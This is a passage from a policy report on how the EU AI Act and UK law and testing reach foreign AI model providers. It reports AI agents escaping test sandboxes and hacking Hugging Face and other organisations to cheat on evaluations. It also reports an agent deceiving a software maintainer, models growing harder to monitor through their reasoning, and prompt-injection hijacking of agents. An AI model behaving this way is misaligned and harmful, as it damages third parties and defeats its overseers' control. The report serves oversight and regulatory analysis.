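Compute is still useful as a first filter. A provider knows the figure before it can test the finished model, and a regulator can check it roughly without access to the weights. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available later and depend on how hard the tester tries. The Act allows for these limits by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.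 For a model designated this way, the extra duties begin only when the Commission tells the provider of its decision, which may be long after people have downloaded the weights.

Designation will work only if the Commission is clear about what it is looking for. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note prioritised reviewing the compute threshold but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

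Even a perfect measure of ability would miss some risks to users. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI found so easy to hijack, was built on V3, whose training compute fell below the threshold. An insecure agent can leak a water company's passwords even if its model is not among the world's most capable. Training compute also has no bearing on who can read the company's data.

### Authorised representatives and open-source exemptions

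*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it places a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the authorities, who can contact it as well as, or instead of, the provider. This gives the AI Office a contact in Europe, but the provider's model weights, engineers and most of its money may still be in China or the United States.

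If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why, according to the part of Article 54 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The AI Office would then lose its European contact for the provider just as it learned of a problem. A representative that depends on the provider's fees may also hesitate to resign and report the provider.

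The open-source exemption frees providers of models without systemic risk from appointing a representative and preparing technical documentation. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about what it was trained on or how the provider complied with copyright law.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if it makes people pay or hand over personal data to get the model, except for data needed purely for security. Providers may still offer optional paid services and place proportionate restrictions on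 dangerous uses.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and anyone can run the model without the paid API. R1 would probably qualify for the exemption unless its total compute exceeded the threshold or the Commission designated it. If it does qualify, DeepSeek would need no representative in the EU for that model, even after the August 2027 deadline.

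The open-source exemption makes sense for research and for small European developers, who gain little from extra paperwork. It also means the AI Office may have no European contact for a foreign model that nobody can withdraw once it has been released. Downstream firms can inspect the weights, but they lose the right to documentation that might have warned them of the model's limits.

### National security and internal use

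The Act leaves national security to the member states. It does not apply to AI systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government agency or a private contractor. A French intelligence service could run a Chinese model for such work without following the Act. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so a provider that also sells its model to an army still has duties to its civilian customers.

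The same exclusion leaves governments free to act against a foreign service for national security reasons that the Act does not cover. For example, France could decide that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable espionage risk even if the AI Office found no breach of the Act. The 27 member states might also reach different conclusions about the same provider.

A company that develops a model and keeps it to itself has generally not placed it on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, as well as models made solely for scientific research. But the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the company relies on the model for work that is essential to a product or service it supplies to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, the Act would still apply to a bank that used its own unreleased model to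 decide who received a loan.

This exclusion is harder to apply to an AI laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write code or test security. The company could call this research, while the AI Office could argue that the work was essential to the company's commercial products. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that exception would apply to an agent that escaped from a contained test. The incidents in the summer of 2026 show that a model can damage companies in Europe before its provider offers it to anyone there.

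### Where Chinese providers stand

None of the main Chinese developers had signed the Code of Practice by September 2026, judging by the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The list named 21 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Baidu were absent, as was the American company Meta.

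A company can decline to sign the Code without breaking the law, but it must then show in some other way how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. These consequences matter most to a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

It is less clear which Chinese providers have appointed authorised representatives. Article 54 requires the representative to give the AI Office a copy of its mandate on request, but does not require anyone to publish it. Some providers may not need a representative, because their open-source models fall below the threshold. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office expected providers to have dealt with the requirement by the time it sent its first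 formal requests on 24 August 2026. He does not name the recipients. Mätzler works for Prighter, which acts as a representative for AI companies and so gains when providers take the duty seriously.

Chinese model developers are also missing from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese signatory. It suggests developers fear that promoting their open-weight models in Europe might lead Beijing to restrict the export of weights, but also that staying out of the code could make complying with EU law more expensive. This reading is plausible, but the article does not quote any company giving it as a reason.

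The same article says that Chinese models with 70 billion parameters or more must meet the systemic-risk duties. The Act contains no such rule. Training a conventional 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Some Chinese developers may therefore believe the law requires more of them than it does.

### What existing UK law covers

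A foreign AI company falls under UK law because of activities such as handling personal data or running a search engine, regardless of whether its model is general-purpose or how much compute went into it.

| UK law | When it covers a foreign AI company | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | It offers services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there, and handles their personal data | Confidential data that is not about people; a model's hacking ability |
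| Online Safety Act 2023 | Its service has links with the UK and lets users share content, searches the web or publishes pornography | Most private conversations with a chatbot that does not search the web; most security flaws |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | It offers a cloud service, search engine or online marketplace in the UK and is not a small business | The behaviour of the model itself; downloaded weights |

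Data protection law reaches furthest. A foreign company that runs a chatbot for British users must handle their personal data lawfully and keep it secure, and usually needs a representative in the UK. The law can also cover a company with no British customers. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal, a British appeal court, ruled that it could apply to Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the web and sold a search service to police forces outside the UK.

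Getting a company to accept this can be difficult. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025 under the EU's very similar law, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Data protection law protects only information about people. If the water company's maintenance reports describe the weak points of its pumps but name nobody, sending them to Hangzhou may be a serious security mistake without breaching it.

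The Online Safety Act deals with illegal content and harm to children. It covers a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users or targets UK users, and sometimes one that poses a serious risk to people in the UK. In January 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, began investigating X over sexualised images people made with xAI's chatbot Grok and shared on the platform. Making the same images privately in a separate chatbot app fell largely outside the Act as it then stood. Ministers could narrow such gaps with their powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. A law about online content would still be poorly suited to regulating a model that helps an attacker break into a company's network.

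The 2018 network regulations require essential services such as water suppliers, and certain digital services, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. A foreign cloud company that serves the UK must follow them and nominate a representative there. A company that sells access to a model through an API may or may not count as a cloud service, since it could argue that it sells answers rather than computing power. Even if it counts, the regulations cover the security of its own networks and systems, and do not require it to test whether the model has a backdoor or will follow instructions in a forged email.

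UK ministers can order telecoms operators to stop using a particular supplier's equipment, as they did with Huawei in 2022. They have no general equivalent power over AI models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules for essential services to more of their suppliers.

The largest gap concerns downloaded weights. If the software firm in Leeds runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot AI neither receives British users' data nor provides them with an online service, so none of the three laws would normally make it responsible for how that copy behaves. British regulators could question the Leeds firm about personal data and the water company about its network security, but both would be accountable for a model they did not make.

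## Obtaining evidence from providers under the EU AI Act

Once the AI Office establishes that the AI Act covers a foreign provider, it needs to know how the company trained its model, what the model can do and what has gone wrong. The company holds nearly all the evidence, usually in the United States or China. The Act therefore makes providers record much of it in advance, and lets the Commission demand the records, question the company and test the model.

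Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. EU institutions particularly wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. A Commission spokesman, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, promised that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it had access to Mythos "if needed".

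### Records that every provider must keep

Article 53 of the AI Act lists the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, starting with technical documentation. The provider must describe how it trained and tested the model, include the results of its evaluations and keep the documentation up to date. It has to send the documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

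The model's provider must give a second set of documents to downstream providers. These must contain enough information about the model's abilities and limits for a company like the Lyon software firm to meet its own legal duties, although the model's provider can protect its trade secrets. The remaining two duties, which apply even to open-source models, are to adopt a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data.

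The documentation that Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires is of limited use for assessing security. A provider must record its tests but can largely choose which ones to run, so one that never tested whether strangers' emails could hijack its agents may have nothing to record about that risk. The documents also describe the model, not the service around it, so they would not help a water company find out whether officials in Beijing or Washington could read its maintenance reports.

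### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models have four more duties under Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the Act's text from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
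- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it against attack.

The duty to protect the model is mainly meant to prevent theft, which for a closed model would have much the same effect as publishing the weights.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that these duties address: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Attackers using a capable model and agents exceeding their instructions, two of the five security risks of foreign services, fit this list well. A foreign government reading customers' data or cutting off the supply does not obviously fit, so the AI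 Office could receive perfect answers to every question under Article 55 and still know little about either risk.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define an "adequate" level of protection or an "undue" delay. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail, turning the article's four duties into ten commitments. Independent experts led the drafting. Following the commitments helps a company show compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

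A signatory first writes a framework, a standing policy on the risks it will accept. For each main risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability and the protections a model would need at each tier. One tier might cover models that can help an expert attack a network, and the next might cover models that can do so alone. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met the systemic-risk condition, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days.

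Before releasing the model, the company identifies the risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, partly because testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. But each company sets its own criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

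The provider then explains its decision in a model report, which the AI Office should have by the day of release. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples are useful because officials may not be able to tell from a score alone that a test was easy or the grading careless. If they read that a model refused 95% of malicious requests, they can look at several exchanges and ask for many more.

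The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, if the company immediately provides a shorter interim version. Millions of people could already be using the model by the time officials read the full report. Companies must also update the report when something undermines it, and normally every six months for their most capable models.

Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The evaluators must be able to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, if it has one. Companies cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days.

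The commitment on theft exempts a closed model if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download, so the exemption covers more closed models as open-weight models improve. This is partly reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than Kimi K3. But an open-weight release in Beijing can reduce the protection that a company in California has promised to give its older models. The commitment ends for an open-weight model when the company publishes the weights.

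The Code's clearest numbers are its deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

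The first report on an incident gives the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company updates this report at least every four weeks while the incident continues. It sends a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Each deadline starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore learn of an incident late and still report it on time. If an attacker used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to shut down the water company's pumps, Moonshot AI would have no logs of the attack and might learn of it only from the news.

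Moonshot has not signed the Code, unlike most of the big American developers. Companies that have not signed still owe the four duties if their models pose systemic risk, but they only have to meet the Act's reporting deadline of "without undue delay". The Code's two-day and five-day limits apply only to companies that chose to sign.

### From a request for information to a test of the model

If the AI Office doubts a provider's account, it can hold talks with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, or go straight to a formal request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers or authorised representative may reply, but the provider remains responsible for its lawyers'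 mistakes.

The next step is to evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to do this in two situations, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of models classed as posing them, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1, the office would have to request information first.

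Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Each kind of access lets a tester check different things. Through an API, a tester can repeat the sort of experiment CAISI ran on DeepSeek, sending an agent thousands of emails containing malicious instructions and counting how many hijack it. But the provider's filters may block some of the emails, which makes it hard to tell what the model would do on its own. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what abilities the refusals were hiding. With the source code, a tester can see how the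 surrounding software handles passwords or isolates an agent, but can learn little about a backdoor in the model, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be and how much traffic it must carry. Without such requirements, a provider could ruin a large test by allowing only a few requests a minute. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

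The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can hold an open call, use a standing list or choose members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. The people who best understand advanced models often have such contracts, so a strict reading could leave few candidates. A provider can object to an expert on these grounds but cannot veto the appointment.

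All these powers depend on the provider's cooperation. If a company in San Francisco refuses to hand over its model's weights, the Commission can fine it and, ultimately, restrict the model in Europe, but it cannot send someone to copy them. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the July 2026 amendments to the Act added powers of inspection and sealing. These cover AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including products such as ChatGPT whose maker also developed the model. Officials could use those powers at a company's office in Dublin, but would need the American authorities' agreement to use them in California.

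A provider's home state can also limit what a willing company hands over. The Code lets a signatory redact its model report where its own country's national security law requires this. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese provider could argue that the AI Office is such a body, and would then have to choose between breaking Chinese law and breaking EU law.

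### The first months of enforcement

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff when its enforcement powers began on 2 August, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

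A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's staff, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing. Even with them, the team is small. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Its evaluation unit has about as many members. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer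 questions about their Article 55 duties, as Mätzler notes.

A wide first round of requests shows which companies will answer and gives the AI Office a signed statement from each to compare later with other evidence. It will not reveal much about any one model unless staff have time to follow up.

The Commission also opened three channels for people outside the AI Office to report problems:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
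|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Suspected violations by providers of general-purpose models, or of systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build a product on someone else's model | A model provider's failure to meet its duties, such as supplying documentation | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | No |

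The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for security, because an engineer may know about a failed test or an unreported breach that no official would think to ask about. Its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask the person follow-up questions without learning their name. Someone working in Hangzhou would take a much greater personal risk by using it than someone in Paris.

A downstream complaint is riskier for a business. The Lyon firm would have to sign it, and PPC Land points out that the provider can gain access to the file when defending itself. Few small firms will want to accuse the supplier of the model their product depends on. The water company could not file a downstream complaint because it only uses the assistant. A complaint about the assistant itself would normally go to a national authority.

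### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these arrangements began before the Commission could use its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Working as an agent, the models got out by exploiting a zero-day in another company's software, which is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

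Once online, the agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and the datasets developers use to train and test them. It reached the production infrastructure, the computers that run the service for customers. According to Stan, the agent did this to cheat on its evaluation. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. A test that scores only the final answer can reward an agent for finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out, and a site that hosts many AI datasets is an obvious place to look.

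Stan calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems, and OpenAI described it as unprecedented. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and hacked into three other organisations.

The EU learned of both incidents from the companies. An official quoted by Euronext said the two providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" and would send more information. The Commission was talking to the companies in private, though the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had complained that Europe's response was silence.

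The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Both companies had signed the Code, which commits them to reporting a serious cyberattack by their model within five days. The official's remark establishes that the Commission heard before the public did, which is a point in favour of the system because neither company was yet at risk of a fine. It does not establish whether they met the five-day deadline.

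In the autumn, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that requests to the leading providers asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments they could not break out of. The requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

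In November, four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which a Commission spokesperson had described to the news site Rapporteur. The Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It also asked where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

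It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. This affects the evidence because outside evaluators and the companies' own staff rely partly on a model's chain of thought to understand its actions. The Code calls for providers to inform the AI Office if that reasoning becomes harder to read. If a model can plan an escape without writing the plan down, even a complete log of its reasoning may contain no warning.

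Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers told journalists in October that it might not, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

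An unreleased model in a laboratory looks exempt, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The case for exemption would also be weaker if customers were already using the model when the test took place, since the research would no longer be happening before release. The Commission therefore needs to establish the exact version and release date of each model involved, and it depends on the companies' records for that too.

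If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could investigate an agent that hacks a European company on a customer's instructions, but not the same agent if it does so during its developer's own tests, even though the harm to the company could be the same.

### How far the AI Office can check what providers declare

In November, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk reports, the organisations objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example those about computing power and test results.

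The description is fair, because the provider estimates the compute that puts its model in the systemic-risk category, decides which risks are acceptable, runs most of the tests, writes the report and judges when an incident is serious enough to disclose. The letter illustrates the difficulty. It presents as established that AI systems had attacked European computers during these incidents, while the Commission was still asking the companies where the EU had been affected.

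The Commission's position is that providers' declarations are only a starting point. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and that dialogue is backed by formal powers. The Commission's conduct since August partly supports this, because it rejected the companies' voluntary documents as inadequate and kept asking questions. But a third round of questions to OpenAI still produces only OpenAI's own account. Up to early December, the Commission had described sending the two companies requests for information, but had not described testing any model under Article 92.

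Test results are the easiest of a provider's claims to verify, because an evaluator with API access can repeat the test. A large gap between the two scores would justify demanding the original records, though it would not prove that the provider had lied, since results vary with the tester's skill and persistence. Officials can roughly check a provider's figure for training compute if they have independent information about the training.

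Evidence about incidents is harder to obtain. A victim may notice a break-in without being able to tell that the intruder was a model that another company was testing. The useful evidence is in the test logs, which the AI Office cannot reconstruct by examining the model months later. The Office could compare those logs with the victim's own, or hear from an employee who thinks the official report is incomplete. The Code commits signatories to keeping incident records for at least five years, but this helps only if they recorded the relevant information at the time.

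Protection against theft is even harder for the Commission to verify. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether an employee could steal its weights. The Code requires companies to pass on the reports of any outside security reviewers, and the Commission can ask for access to the machines, but a proper inspection would require sending specialists to data centres, most of which are outside Europe.

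Open-weight models remove some of these difficulties. Because ENISA and the Joint Research Centre could download a Chinese company's models, they did not need its permission, an API account or a formal decision to start testing them. They can also run as many attacks as they like without the provider watching. But they cannot download the training data, the results of the company's internal tests or records of how other people have used their copies.

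## Testing models in the UK without a legal right of access

Unlike the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot order a company to hand over a model. It has still tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies. AISI needs the developer's agreement for full access to a closed model, but it can test an open-weight model using only the published file.

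### What companies agree to

The government set up AISI in 2023, the year of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. The Bletchley agreement has no legal force. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were worried by accounts that AISI could not get access to some models before release.

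AISI sometimes gets much more access to a model than a paying customer does. It may see the model before public release, and in some tests it uses a version with the safeguards turned off. Only the developer can turn off safeguards that run on its own computers.

Much of AISI's published work concerns hacking. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks like the one Kimi K3 attacked. AISI also tests safeguards and studies whether overseers could catch a misbehaving agent. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in December that several properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

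AISI publishes some of its results and keeps others internal, and developers are not obliged to act on any of them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. If AISI thought a model too dangerous to release, it could tell the company, ministers and the public, but the company could still release it.

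### A closed American model with its safeguards off

On 1 December, AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest range. Unlike the 32-step range AISI used for Kimi K3 in July, Zero Energy has no deliberately built path to the target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers planned the network around likely threats and reviewed its security, and the models had to find any remaining way in.

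In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. An older model, GPT-6 Astra, also broke into the network.

The conditions favoured the models because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and, as Thesis9 notes, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But luck would not explain 12 successes out of 12, and the test had no planted path, which removes one of the main objections to AISI's earlier tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

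AISI could not have run this experiment as an ordinary customer. If OpenAI had refused to disable the safeguards, a poor score might have meant only that the filters were working, and British organisations would have had less warning.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

In July, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older American models to find which ones they matched.

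Of the 70 narrow tasks, 18 needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treated the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

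AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare for what the newest closed models can do.

The lower prices of Chinese models make this more urgent. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the Chinese models on the developers' own services.

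Refusals had little effect on the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, AISI asked again. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a determined attacker might.

Testing is harder while a Chinese model is available only as a hosted service. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in the week after its launch, before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on the 41 browser flaws.

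Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot released the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a June model that Anthropic restricts to selected organisations. On a small simulated network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither got through Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

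The test supports AISI's claim that the two models are comparable, at least on networks that nobody is defending, but a difference of one attempt in ten is too small to show that Kimi is better at hacking. Kimi never refused a task, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Five months after the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June, anyone could download a Chinese model with similar abilities.

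AISI's result came after Moonshot had published the weights, so even an alarming score could no longer affect who had the model. AISI can warn companies at risk of attacks using Kimi. To influence the release, AISI would have needed the model in September or October, and Moonshot would have had to act on the findings.

### Washington's say over British tests

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said it had made the model available only to a group of US organisations and was working with the US government to extend access.

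Later that month, the reason became clearer when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and justified this by saying, "Because they're American companies".

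*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, helps explain the dispute by distinguishing access for governments, for independent evaluators who check a model's safety, and for defenders who use a model to find flaws in software. AISI is both an evaluator and part of the British government. Anthropic might regard it as a useful safety check, while American officials might see another state getting early access to a powerful hacking tool.

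On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that Britain had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, including at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

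In those weeks, AISI also paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after one of its agents tried to deceive a software maintainer during a test. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened that access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design, with help from the NCSC. It was ready to resume most testing around the start of October. Even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in late August, AISI would probably have had to wait to run its most dangerous tests.

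### Whether a legal duty would work better

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to its results. AISI and its American counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch. OpenAI let AISI test its strongest models with the hacking safeguards off, although the tests led to headlines few companies would welcome. A company may be more open with scientists who want to understand a model than with a regulator that can fine it. AISI also had years to recruit specialists and build its ranges, and a new legal power would have been little use without them.

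The EU offers some support for this view, because the AI Office has the power to test models but has produced much less than AISI. But it gained that power only in August, and its evaluation unit is about a third of AISI's size. The comparison is stronger evidence that skilled staff matter than that legal powers do harm. Parliament could require companies to provide models and still leave the testing to AISI.

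The main weakness of voluntary access is that it can fail when a model is most worrying. A company has little reason to withhold a weak model. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, a powerful model with relaxed safeguards, before its release. Access may also come too late for testers to do much before a launch, and a company can ignore their findings. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill might also soften its criticism to keep getting models, though AISI's publications on OpenAI do not suggest that it does.

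A legal duty would not necessarily have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. If the duty applied to models released in Britain, as the EU's does to models placed on its market, Anthropic could have replied that it had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If the duty applied to any model capable of harming Britain, Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and a request from its own government. It might have welcomed a legal reason to refuse a request, but a formal order like the one in June would have left it no such choice.

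### The bill that never came

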